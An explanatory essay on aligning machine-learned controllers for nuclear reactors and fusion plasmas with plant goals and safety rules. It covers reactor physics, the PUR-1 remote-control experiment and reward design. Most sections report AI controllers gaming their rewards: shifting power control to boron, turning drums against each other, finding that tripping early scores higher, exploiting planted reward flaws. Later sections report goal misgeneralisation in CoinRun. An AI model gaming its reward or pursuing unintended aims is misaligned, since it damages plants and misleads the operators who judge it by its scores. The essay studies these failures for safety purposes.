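# Can AI that controls reactors be kept consistent with human goals and safety rules?

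## What are the goals and safety rules of a reactor plant, and what does AI decide there?

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain reaction in uranium or a similar fuel and gives off heat, which most plants use to make steam for a turbine. The controller is the program that decides how the plant's actuators (its rods, valves and pumps) move. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as short formulas with a few adjustable numbers, and licensed operators have supervised them or moved the rods themselves. Researchers are now trying machine-learned controllers on nuclear reactors, fusion machines and chemical reactors. A wrong decision in any of these plants can wreck equipment or injure people. Anyone who installs a learned controller will want to know whether its decisions serve the operators' goals and follow the plant's safety rules, a concern AI researchers call alignment.

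### How a reactor's power rises and falls

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power is steady when k = 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Engineers usually work with reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is zero when power is steady.

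Nearly all the neutrons appear almost at the instant of fission. If there were no others, no motor could move a rod fast enough to keep the reaction in hand. But a small fraction, β, emerges later, over a span from under a second to a minute or so, as certain fission products decay. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, put this fraction at 0.75 per cent for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, and model its power with the standard equations:

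dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) · n + Σ λᵢCᵢ

dCᵢ/dt = (βᵢ/Λ) · n − λᵢCᵢ

Here n is the neutron population, which is proportional to power, and Λ is the average time from one neutron generation to the next. Cᵢ is the stock of decaying nuclei in each of six groups, λᵢ is the rate at which that group decays, and βᵢ is its share of β. While ρ stays below β, the first term is negative, so the population can grow only as delayed neutrons arrive. With PUR-1's figures, a reactivity of 0.001 multiplies power by 2.7 roughly every 55 seconds. With prompt neutrons alone, and a neutron lifetime of a ten-thousandth of a second, the same increase would take a tenth of a second. For this reason, Theos and colleagues treat β as a strict ceiling on k − 1.

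Control rods contain a material such as boron that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers reactivity and pulling them out raises it. Some designs for microreactors (reactors small enough to travel by truck) instead surround the core with rotating drums that have absorber on one side, and motors turn that side towards the fuel or away from it. PUR-1 has three rods. In one test that Theos and colleagues describe, operators corrected small drifts with a regulating rod, changed the power level with a second rod, and moved the third and strongest rod only at startup and shutdown. In pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, operators also dissolve boron in the cooling water. This boron acts evenly throughout the core, but changing its concentration is slow because it requires pumping water in and out. Operators therefore use it to compensate for the gradual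 depletion of the fuel over months, and use the rods for fast changes.

The core also has its own feedback. Hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, and hotter water is less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they cause fission. In a well-designed water-cooled reactor, both effects lower reactivity when power rises, which damps disturbances before any controller acts.

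Xenon makes power harder to control. The isotope xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other fission product. Most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of nearly seven hours, and it disappears partly by its own decay and partly by absorbing neutrons. When operators cut power, absorption immediately removes less xenon, while iodine produced at the higher power keeps decaying into more of it. Xenon therefore builds up for several hours, which lowers reactivity, and then declines. To hold power constant, the controller has to add reactivity and later remove it, hours after the original power cut. In a large core, xenon levels can also swing between top and bottom, so that one end runs too hot while total power looks steady.

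This is the main reason load-following, raising and lowering a reactor's power to match demand on the grid, is hard, but there are others. Each swing makes the fuel pellets expand and shrink inside their metal tubes. Moving the control rods wears their drives and distorts the distribution of power in the core. Changing the boron concentration produces water that the plant must process, and towards the end of a fuel cycle, when little boron is left, diluting it further takes very large volumes of water. Fuel is also a small part of a nuclear plant's costs, so running below full power saves little money.

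### Goals, limits and the protection system

A plant's owners want it to deliver electricity on schedule, with little wear and low spending on fuel, waste and staff. These goals trade off against each other, and missing one by a little is a small loss. Theos and colleagues name several goals that their software's optimiser could use to choose among rod movements, including limiting the build-up of neutron absorbers such as xenon, slowing fuel use and lengthening the time between refuellings.

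Safety rules are not part of that trade-off. Operating limits set the conditions under which the plant may run: its power, temperatures and pressures, the positions of its control rods, and the equipment that must be in working order. If the plant goes outside a limit, operators must bring it back within a stated time or shut it down. Beyond these limits are the trip setpoints, the measured values at which equipment automatically shuts the reactor down, which is called a trip or scram. Designers choose setpoints that trip the reactor before fuel or piping would be damaged, with a margin for instrument error and the time the rods take to fall. In many pressurised-water reactors, the high-power setpoint is about 109 per cent of full power.

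The control system runs the plant in normal operation to meet its goals. It is complex, and engineers adjust it often. A separate protection system does little except compare measurements with setpoints and trip the reactor. Several channels measure the same quantity, and a trip usually requires two out of four to agree, so one faulty sensor can neither cause nor prevent a trip. Electric current holds the control rods up, so they drop if power is lost.

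Engineers keep the control and protection systems independent because the protection system may have to stop an accident that began in the control system. If both relied on a single sensor for reactor power and it read too low, the controller would pull rods out to raise power, and the protection system would not trip the reactor because it would be using the same false reading. The two systems therefore have separate sensors, logic and power supplies. Where the control system uses a signal from the protection system, an isolating device lets information pass only in that direction. US design criteria for power reactors require this separation.

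The division extends to the hardware in the core. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) describes a design for a sodium-cooled microreactor, the VSLLIM, with a central assembly of 19 boron-carbide rods for emergency shutdown, separate from the three groups of rods that regulate power. PUR-1, a far smaller reactor, also trips automatically when certain measurements pass their limits, according to *Digital Control System Purdue University*, a brochure from Curtiss-Wright, which supplied its controls.

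This independence is more valuable with a learned controller, because nobody can list in advance all the ways the controller might fail. But when the protection system trips a power reactor, the plant goes off the grid for hours or days and its metal undergoes thermal shock, so a controller that causes a trip every month is a bad controller even if every trip works.

### Feedback, prediction and learning

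Most industrial control rests on a formula known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller subtracts the measured value from the target to get an error, e, and computes its move as

u = K₁ · e + K₂ · ∫e dt + K₃ · de/dt

The first term of a PID controller reacts to the present error, the second to error that has accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants by hand until the plant responds quickly without overshooting. One of the controllers at PUR-1 uses this method to move a rod according to the gap between measured and target power. Anyone can read a PID controller's aim from its target. But the formula contains no limits, so engineers must add them around it. It also contains no forecast, so the controller responds to xenon only once power has begun to drift.

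A model predictive control (MPC) system uses a model of the plant to calculate what various sequences of moves would do over the next seconds or minutes. It picks the best sequence that stays within the limits, makes only the first move, then measures again and repeats. The MPC controller at PUR-1 has limits on reactor power, the reactivity it may insert and how fast power may change. MPC expresses goals and rules separately, with goals as a quantity to minimise and rules as conditions that every acceptable solution must meet. How closely the real plant stays within those conditions depends on how accurate the model is.

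In reinforcement learning, a program learns the control rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, rather than having engineers write it. At each step, the program observes the state of the plant, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that stands in for what the designers want. Over many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. The resulting rule, called a policy, gives an action for every state the program observes and is typically a neural network.

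El-Genk and Schriener trained such policies to withdraw the rods of the VSLLIM during startup, using a simulation of the reactor. One network chose the rod movements while another evaluated the choices. The trained policies came within 1.6 per cent of the target rod positions, and within 0.7 per cent once the team had loaded them into a programmable logic controller, the kind of rugged computer that runs factory equipment. They were compared with a startup under a conventional feedback controller, so the result shows that a learned policy can match hand-designed control in this task, not that it can improve on it. The same team had earlier trained networks by supervised learning, to reproduce correct answers from recorded examples. Those networks predicted rod positions very accurately but performed worse when they ran the simulated reactor, and the team dropped them. Accuracy on recorded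 data is weak evidence of how well a controller will perform, because a controller's own actions affect the inputs it receives next.

There is some evidence that learned policies have an advantage over PID. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the two on the control drums of a simulated microreactor. As random noise in the power measurements increased, the learned policies kept their errors lower than PID did and moved the drums less. Less movement means less wear, which is one of the plant's real goals. Several policies trained together also learned to turn the drums independently while keeping the core symmetric, which a single policy failed to learn. However, these results come from a simulator, and noise with a regular statistical distribution is easier to handle than a sensor that sticks or drifts.

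### The alignment problem for plants

In a reactor plant, alignment depends on whether the controller steers the plant towards the right outcome, and whether it stays within the safety rules whatever outcome it is steering towards.

Engineers can identify a PID controller's goal by looking at its target, but with a learned policy they know what they rewarded, and training may have produced a different goal. The reward may also leave things out. If it counts only errors in power, for example, training does nothing to discourage wear on the rod drives. A component outside the controller, such as a safety filter that checks each command before it reaches the actuators, can keep the plant within its rules without any information about the controller's goal.

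An AI controller can have the right goals without following the safety rules, or the reverse. One with the right goals can still push the plant past a limit because a sensor has drifted. Another might stay within every limit for ten years, never causing a trip, while it moves control rods needlessly and ages the plant early. The protection system enforces only the safety rules that have a setpoint, not the plant's goals.

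In March 2026, Chatzidakis (2026), the associate director of PUR-1, presented to a US microreactor research programme a control scheme that handles goals and safety rules separately. Fixed rules first narrow the moves that the software may consider. A neural network then forecasts the effect of each remaining move, and a scoring system grades the forecasts by how well they meet the goals. The software chooses the highest-scoring move that is not forecast to exceed a safety constraint. Because this safety check relies on forecasts, it would miss a dangerous move that the network wrongly predicts to be harmless.

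### The PUR-1 demonstration

The most advanced publicly known use of a learned controller with a working fission reactor in the United States is an experiment at PUR-1, a reactor built underground on Purdue University's campus that dates from 1962. PUR-1 is an obvious place to try software control because its staff replaced the analogue controls with digital ones in 2019. According to Purdue's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, it is the only all-digital reactor licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

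Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026) reports that a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically, in real time. The experiment linked high-performance computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft Azure cloud centre in Virginia. Software calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor through DeepLynx, the laboratory's data and control platform. Nobody at the Indiana site moved a rod by hand. The team first used an ordinary automatic adjustment system, which the laboratory calls a digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. The task was to hold power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations.

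Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's work on scientific computing and AI, said that "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say in this experiment". Theos and colleagues describe an auxiliary rod at Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, that is very probably the one in the announcement. The rod is made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container on an aluminium arm, which a small actuator moves up and down in the reactor pool. It belongs to a separate testbed with its own controller. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which passes information one way only, and the software sends commands only to the testbed. If the July experiment used this arrangement, the learned model could change the neutron population slightly with one weak rod, but it could not send commands to the reactor's own three control rods or its trip. The experiment's safety would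 then have depended on how the engineers wired it rather than on what the model had learned.

The other ingredient was the reactor's digital twin, a simulation of that particular plant that takes in its measurements as it runs. Purdue's group completed a first version in 2023. The current one has to keep pace with a reactor whose control system updates every second, and detailed physics codes are much too slow. A single calculation of the neutrons in the core took about two hours before the group tuned it. The group therefore ran about 2,500 such calculations in advance and trained fast approximate models on the results. Over two cycles in which operators took the reactor from zero to 10 per cent power, then to 65 per cent and back to zero, the twin's estimate of power differed from the measured value by 9.2 per cent on average. Theos and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the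 curves that relate rod position to reactivity, and to small errors that add up from one model to the next.

An error of that size is tolerable in a tool that advises an operator, but more worrying in a simulator used to train a controller, because the controller learns the simulator's mistakes along with the physics. The neutron flux map from one of the twin's fast models differed from the detailed simulation by 3.62 per cent on average, and from measurements with gold foils in the reactor by 17.81 per cent. The two figures cover different places in the core, so they are not strictly comparable, but the model's good match with the simulation clearly did not carry over to the reactor. Theos and colleagues also warn that models trained on past or synthetic data become unreliable once the reactor moves outside the conditions in that data, and need regular checks and retraining.

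The demonstration shows that a learned model can sit in a live control loop spanning half a continent and trim the power of a real reactor, but it provides little evidence about a power plant. PUR-1 is licensed for 10 kilowatts, which Purdue University compares to the consumption of ten microwave ovens. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, some 300,000 times as much. The difficulties of load-following hardly arise at PUR-1's scale. In an earlier experiment that Theos and colleagues cite, the water near the top of the pool warmed by about a fifth of a degree an hour, so temperature feedback is weak, and the reactor makes too little xenon to matter. PUR-1 also has no turbine and no grid to follow.

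The adjustments were also small, and Idaho National Laboratory's announcement does not give their size, the remaining error or the length of the run. It does not compare the learned model with the ordinary loop that preceded it either, so we cannot tell whether the learning improved anything. It mentions no occasion when the safety controls had to override the software, so their priority over it, however well founded, went untested.

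The laboratory says the test was done "for the first time" without qualification, but Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, limits the claim to the United States. Automatic control of a research reactor's power is decades old, and engineers were comparing digital control laws for it by the early 1990s, so the new elements are the remote operation and the learned model.

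### AI in commercial plants

Public reports, which are fullest for the United States, so far show no learned controller in the control loop of a commercial power reactor. An unpublicised trial is possible, particularly in countries whose plants already have digital controls. In the United States, a learned controller would have little to connect to, because Purdue University says the digital equipment at reactors other than its own is mostly limited to sensors.

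AI has nevertheless spread quickly through the American fleet, mostly as a search tool. *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have been able to bring AI into their operations this year and that most have done so. The figure refers to NIVA, an assistant from the California company Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one part of NIVA that answers plain-language questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and another that deals with operating experience. Constellation Energy, which owns the country's largest nuclear fleet, already uses it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) presented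 Diablo Canyon in California as the first nuclear plant to use AI, which the plant adopted to help with regulatory compliance.

This kind of assistant can still affect safety, because an engineer may act on a wrong answer about a procedure. But a person has to act on the answer before it can affect the plant, and the protection system is a backup if both the assistant and the person are wrong.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences wants to go much further. In July 2026 it presented ADANES in Shanghai, a five-layer AI system intended to control reactors from design through decommissioning. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, reports that nuclear officials regard full integration of AI as inevitable, but points out that today's opaque language models fit badly with the transparency that nuclear safety demands. ADANES is still a plan, and unlike the AI that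 moved an auxiliary rod at PUR-1, it has not yet moved anything in a real reactor.

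## How can a controller score well and still do the wrong thing?

Reinforcement learning takes no account of a goal that the designers leave out of the reward. AI researchers call the gap between the stated reward and the intended goal goal misspecification. The learning itself may have worked perfectly. (A policy can also end up with an aim that its reward never favoured, which is a different failure.)

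### What goes into a reward

A typical reward for a reactor controller subtracts three costs at each time step:

r = −a · |P − P*| − b · |Δu| − c · v

Here P is the reactor's power and P* is the grid's power demand, both as percentages of full power. Δu is how far the actuators moved, and v is 1 while the plant is outside a safety limit and 0 otherwise.

Only the ratios between the weights a, b and c matter, since doubling all three leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ratio of b to a sets how much power error the designers would accept to avoid a degree of rod or drum movement. The ratio of c to a sets how many points of power error are as bad as a minute outside a limit, but a plant's operating rules don't allow time outside a limit to be traded for smaller power error.

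Rewards elsewhere in industry follow the same pattern. In *HOFLON* (2025), a method for start-ups and product changes in process plants, the reward for a paper machine penalizes the squared error in the paper's weight, ash and moisture, and the squared change in the actuators. It rises when the error shrinks from one step to the next.

The movement term is there because learned policies often swing actuators from one extreme to the other. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) warns that these swings wear out the actuators and work worse in practice than in simulation.

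Methods exist that keep safety limits separate from the reward, but *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a paper on chemical plants, reports that in practice engineers mostly turn the limits into penalties. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), a study of how to shut down a fusion plasma safely, uses small penalties for "soft" limits and large ones for "hard" limits. A controller can still break a hard limit of this kind if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty, so rules that it must not trade away have to take a form other than penalties.

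### Two constructed examples

Neither of these examples describes a real plant. In both, a is 1 per minute and actuator movement costs nothing.

In the first case, demand rises faster than the reactor can follow within its limits. A controller that stays within the limits lags 3 points behind for 40 minutes, for a total penalty of 120. A controller that breaks a limit for 10 minutes keeps up with demand and receives a penalty of 10c. If c is below 12 per minute, breaking the limit earns the higher reward, and training will favour it. A designer might well have thought a c of 10 was severe, since it equals the penalty for a power error of 10 points.

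The safe value of c also depends on the demand and on how often the aggressive manoeuvre breaks the limit. If the lag were 6 points instead of 3, c would have to exceed 24. If the manoeuvre breaks the limit only once in a hundred attempts, its expected penalty is 0.1c, and c has to exceed 1,200 before caution scores higher. If designers pick a huge c to be safe, the penalty outweighs everything else in the reward, and the policy may learn to do almost nothing.

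*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) ranks the rules instead. Its controller for an Australian university's cooling plant receives a large negative reward until it meets all the hard constraints, in order of priority. Only then can it receive a positive reward. Within a single time step, no energy saving can make up for a violation. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps, so later gains could still outweigh a violation.

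In the second example, suppose the controller is in a difficult stretch where it loses 1 point for every remaining minute. Tripping the reactor loses 200 points and ends the episode, meaning one training run. With 600 minutes left, carrying on would lose 600 points, so the best policy is to trip the reactor at once. The designers meant the 200-point penalty to deter trips, but tripping gives the better score whenever more than 200 minutes remain.

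The answer also depends on the discount factor, γ. Most training algorithms multiply each reward by this number, which is slightly below 1, once for each time step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, the 600 minutes reduce the total score by only about 100, and the early trip no longer gives a higher score.

In *Generating Daily Load-Following Operation Scenarios by using Pre-trained Reinforcement Learning*, Bang and Kim (2026) kept their reward positive because, with negative rewards, a policy might do best by violating the safety constraint to end the episode. With positive rewards, a longer episode always earns more. This removes the incentive to end an episode early, but it also means training favours policies that delay a shutdown even when operators would want one.

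### A reward that left out boron

Bang and Kim's study also contains what is probably the clearest published case of a misspecified reward in reactor control. At the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, they trained a network to plan load-following for the APR1400, a large Korean pressurised-water reactor. Each day the plan had to take the reactor from full power to 50 per cent over two hours, hold it there for eight, and return it to full power over two more. The network produced a schedule of rod movements rather than running a plant live, and a core-analysis code called RAST-K simulated the result.

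The safety concern was the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core. Engineers measure it with the axial shape index, or ASI, which is zero when the two halves produce equal power. The limit in the study is 0.3 in either direction, where one half produces about 1.9 times as much power as the other. The reward depended on this index alone:

r = 10 · (max(0, (0.5 − |ASI|) / 0.5))³

Bang and Kim deliberately left rod movement and boron out of the score. If the score combined several quantities, a plan with good boron use and poor rod movement could score as high as a plan with the reverse, and the network could not learn from the score which quantity to improve.

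The trained network's plan kept the index within 0.2 for all 96 simulated hours, well inside the limit. But as training progressed, the network moved the rods less and less, because rod movement distorts the distribution of power and so lowers the score. The power still had to come down, and in this simulation RAST-K automatically set the boron concentration to whatever the target power required. Boron therefore controlled power that the designers had meant the rods to control. Using boron leaves radioactive waste, and one of the designers' aims was to use little of it. The plan would be useless in the boron-free small reactors that Bang and Kim also have in mind, where rods must do most of the power control.

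The formula's second weakness is that it has no extra penalty for crossing the safety limit. An index of 0.29 gives a reward of 0.74 and an index of 0.31 gives 0.55, on a scale that runs up to 10. Bang and Kim also trained a network without first showing it examples of acceptable plans. After 50 rounds of training, its average reward was 451, against 463 for the main network. Its worst index was 0.316, which is outside the limit, while the main network's was 0.247. The rewards differ by less than 3 per cent, so anyone comparing the two networks by reward alone would hardly notice that one broke the safety rule.

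### Control drums that worked against each other

In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Michigan team simulated a 22-megawatt reactor with eight control drums. Each control policy earned a reward of 2 − |P − P*| every second, and a training episode ended if the error, |P − P*|, passed 5 points. Because of the constant 2, a policy gains by keeping the episode going while the error is below 2 points. Between 2 and 5 points the reward is negative, so a policy stuck there would score higher by ending the episode, as in the constructed example of the early trip.

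In a 200-second test, one policy that could turn each of the eight drums separately had the lowest average error of any controller in the study, at 0.13 points compared with 0.37 for PID. But it turned some drums inwards while turning others outwards. Their effects on total power cancelled out, so the reward stayed high. The study's measure of drum movement was 228 degrees for this policy, compared with 92 for PID.

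In a real core, drums working against each other would distort the power distribution. The simulator could not show this because it treated the core as a single point with one power level. In a 20,000-second run, the same policy's average error rose to 2.22 points and its drum movement to 2,471 degrees. When the team disabled one drum, most of the others soon reached the ends of their travel, leaving few to control the power.

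To discourage uneven movement, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to k times the difference between the highest and lowest drum speeds. With k above 1, the policy tended to learn not to move the drums at all, which made the penalty zero. With k below 1, the penalty made little difference. Even at k = 1, the policy needed several attempts to train and still moved the drums unevenly.

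Changing the controller's structure solved the problem. The team trained a single policy and ran eight copies of it, one for each drum. Each copy received the reactor's power and the angle of its own drum, so drums that started at the same angle got the same command. The symmetry came from this design rather than from learning, and the reward had no symmetry term.

This version's error on the short test was 0.39 points. That is three times the single policy's error, though still small for a power plant. The University of Michigan news release *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* calls it only slightly higher. Of the three learned controllers that could move drums separately, an operator would want only the one that scored worst on the rewarded quantity.

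Symmetrical drum movement is a stand-in for an even distribution of power. The team accepts that perfect symmetry is unlikely to be right for a reactor's whole life. As the core ages, keeping the power even may require the uneven movements that this design rules out.

### Automating the reward

Finding a workable weight by hand takes many training runs. Seoung and Lee (2026), at South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, automated part of this work in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*. Their controller moves two valves in a simulated pressurised-water reactor to adjust the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The level starts at about 70 or 30 per cent, and the target is 50 per cent. The reward adds 10 points when the level is within one percentage point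 of the target, subtracts the squared error, and subtracts a further squared penalty whenever the level is below the target.

A second learning program adds a bonus, known as shaping, to guide the controller while it learns:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a score for each water level, s is the state before a move and s′ is the state after it. Each move adds the score of the level it reaches, and the next move subtracts it. The bonuses therefore cancel over an episode, with the factor γ offsetting the effect of discounting, so a controller cannot collect extra reward by cycling through the same water levels. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Every ten episodes, Seoung and Lee's second program checks the controller's performance and adjusts the seven numbers that define Φ.

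This guarantee that shaping cannot change which policy is best also means that automated shaping cannot fix a reward that favours the wrong policy. People still decide how to weight tracking against the penalty for low water. Seoung and Lee tried penalty weights of 0, 10, 20 and 30 against a tracking weight of 1.

When the level had to fall, a penalty weight of 10 gave better results than no penalty on both measures. The squared error dropped from 303.5 to 266.8, and the measure of low water dropped from 1.414 to 0.011. But doubling the weight to 20 raised them again, to 293.2 and 0.517. When the level had to rise, heavier penalties improved one measure and worsened the other. Increasing the weight from 0 to 20 reduced the measure of low water from 4.056 to 2.904 but raised the squared error from 50.7 to 88.4. The study had only eight experiments, one for each weight and direction, so chance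 may explain some of the irregularity. Still, nobody could have predicted these results from the weights.

The study's definition of a safety violation is also a stand-in for danger. It counts any water level below the 50 per cent target as a violation, but the simulation treats the level as having collapsed only below 17 or above 99 per cent. A controller that held the water at 49 per cent would commit constant violations without being in danger, while one that let it rise to 95 per cent would commit none.

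### Rewards for fusion plasma

Researchers have tested reward design more on real fusion machines than on fission reactors. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold a ring of hot plasma in place, usually for seconds at a time, so researchers can try a policy on many separate discharges. In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Google DeepMind and its partners used reinforcement learning to control the coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak. They followed it in 2024 with a paper on making the method practical. In both papers, the reward depended partly on the plasma's position.

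*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a later controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in California, that offers a way around the problem that led Bang and Kim to reward a single quantity. Its reward has three parts, for the plasma's outer boundary, its magnetic centre and the point where the boundary's field lines cross. Each part is 1 when the plasma is on target and 0.1 when it is 8 centimetres off. The designers combine the parts with a formula that gives most weight to the lowest. If two parts are perfect and the third is at 0.1, a plain average would give 0.7, while the usual form of this formula gives about 0.12. A policy therefore gains little by doing well on two goals and neglecting the third. The designers still have to put every goal on a common scale, which here means deciding that an 8-centimetre error in the boundary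 is as bad as one in the centre.

The study of plasma shutdown at TCV applies a constant penalty at every time step until the plasma reaches a safe state. In a power plant, this kind of penalty can lead a controller to trip the reactor early, but it suits a plasma shutdown because the designers want the shutdown to finish quickly.

The most recent test on a real machine took place on EXL-50U, a tokamak belonging to the Chinese company ENN. Its plasma tends to drift up or down until it hits the wall. In one series of 251 discharges, 38 per cent ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift caused 77 per cent of those losses. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy to hold the plasma at the right height with a very short reward:

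r = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|

Z is the plasma's distance from the middle of the machine, so the policy earns reward by bringing the plasma closer. Without discounting, the terms would cancel and the total would be the error at the start minus the error at the end. A plasma that swung by several centimetres and returned at the last moment would score as well as one that stayed still. With discounting, the total over a long episode becomes

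|Z₀| − (1 − γ) · (|Z₁| + γ|Z₂| + γ²|Z₃| + …)

and an error at any moment lowers it. Again the discount factor, nominally a training setting, supplies part of the goal.

Xing and colleagues used the policy on more than ten real discharges and compared it with PID on seven. PID ran for a tenth of a second and the policy ran for the next tenth, so conditions were similar but not identical. Both typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of the target on average, and the policy used less coil voltage every time. The reward has no term for voltage, so this saving is a by-product, and a policy retrained for a different plasma could lose it without any drop in reward.

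### Goodhart's law

This general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning, it means that training at first improves both the reward and the result the designers want, but beyond some point the reward keeps rising while the result gets worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) found that optimising an imperfect reward often has this effect across a wide range of simulated tasks.

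Optimising harder against a flawed simulator can make a bad choice of policy more likely. Suppose a designer scores 10,000 candidate policies in a simulator. Their true merits differ by only a few points, but ten of them exploit a flaw in the simulator that adds 50 points to their scores. If the designer picks at random from the 1,000 highest scorers, the chance of getting one of those ten is 1 per cent, but if the designer picks from the top ten, it is 100 per cent.

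*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sets out a more general version. The score M is the true value G plus an error ξ. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, selecting for a high score keeps finding good policies. If extreme errors are more common, the top scores come mostly from error. The link between score and value then weakens and can reverse, in which case further optimisation does harm. Mathematicians have proved such results only for particular families of distributions.

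To know where the harm begins, a designer would need to know how ξ is distributed, and therefore what G is. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write down G for a general-purpose AI system, because human preferences are vague and depend on context. They conclude that developers cannot predict where the harm begins and should limit how far they optimise.

However, Karwowski's work includes a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline. Any such guarantee needs an assumption about how far the reward can be from the true goal. If the reward could be wrong in any way at all, even the first step of training might do harm.

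Learning algorithms can find flaws in their reward. Maier and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the program circled endlessly to collect points at checkpoints and never finished the race. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), researchers planted a flaw in the reward of a simulated robot arm, in a place where random movements were unlikely to reveal it. A standard algorithm consistently found it once a target appeared in that area. Another task imitates a faulty sensor in a walking robot by giving a large bonus when the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard.

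These researchers put the flaws there on purpose, so their tests are weak evidence of how often flaws occur by accident. There is less evidence from reactors. The boron and drum cases both come from simulations, and commercial power reactors cannot provide evidence as long as none has a learned controller in its control loop. Published studies also tend to describe the reward a team settled on and not the ones it abandoned, so the frequency of these flaws is unknown.

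### Are plant goals simple enough to write down?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research problems, mentions the view that bad rewards are individual design mistakes, to be avoided case by case. For a reactor, this view is quite plausible. Maier and colleagues' argument depends on goals that nobody can write down, such as truthfulness or fairness. An engineer can reply that a plant's goals involve a short list of quantities, such as power, temperatures, rod travel, boron and waste, and that instruments measure nearly all of them. Designers can then calculate the true value of each policy, or something close to it, and see where it differs from the reward.

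The boron case supports the engineer. Bang and Kim recorded ten quantities for every simulated hour, including boron concentration, so they could see the problem in their data. They propose adding terms for boron and rod movement to the reward. The Michigan team caught its wasteful policy in a similar way, by measuring drum movement that it had not rewarded. Neither team could have found the breaking point from the formula alone, but both found the fault before anyone installed a controller. If designers track the unrewarded quantities throughout training, they can stop when one of them starts to get worse. The claim that designers cannot find the breaking point is therefore too strong for goals that the simulator calculates.

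Even with few goals, designers still have to choose how to weight them. Bang and Kim will have to decide how much boron is worth a given improvement in the power balance, and Seoung and Lee's results suggest that this will take several attempts. Once boron is in the reward, it can also no longer serve as an independent check. A policy that games the new reward will do so through some other quantity, so designers will need other measurements, kept out of the reward, to catch it.

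A simulator can also leave out conditions that a plant can measure. Power reactors have instruments that detect an uneven core, but the Michigan simulator had no way to represent one. Drum movement happened to reveal the problem, but a policy that distorted the core with little movement might have gone unnoticed. Measurements can be wrong too. The Michigan reward uses measured power, which is harmless in a simulator with perfect sensors. But if a policy kept learning in a plant where the power sensor had drifted, it would receive full reward for holding the reactor at the wrong power.

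The engineer's reply is weakest for slow damage. Fatigue in pipes, wear in rod drives and cracks in fuel cladding build up over months or years, and engineers often find them only during inspections. The Michigan team trained its policies on episodes of 200 seconds, and Bang and Kim's episodes lasted four days. A reward can include an estimate of the damage each movement does, but that estimate is another stand-in, and the plant may run for years before anyone can check it.

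## Can a controller acquire aims that nobody gave it?

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its reward specifies exactly what the designers want. Many different rules could earn nearly all the reward available in training. One might follow the designers' goal, while another follows some quantity that happened to move with the goal in the simulator. Both would score about equally in training, and the difference would appear only when the goal and the quantity stopped moving together in the plant. AI researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It differs from incompetence because the policy still acts skilfully, but towards the wrong result.

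### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of programs acquiring aims that nobody gave them, using simple video games. In CoinRun, a program starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers later moved it, the trained program still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

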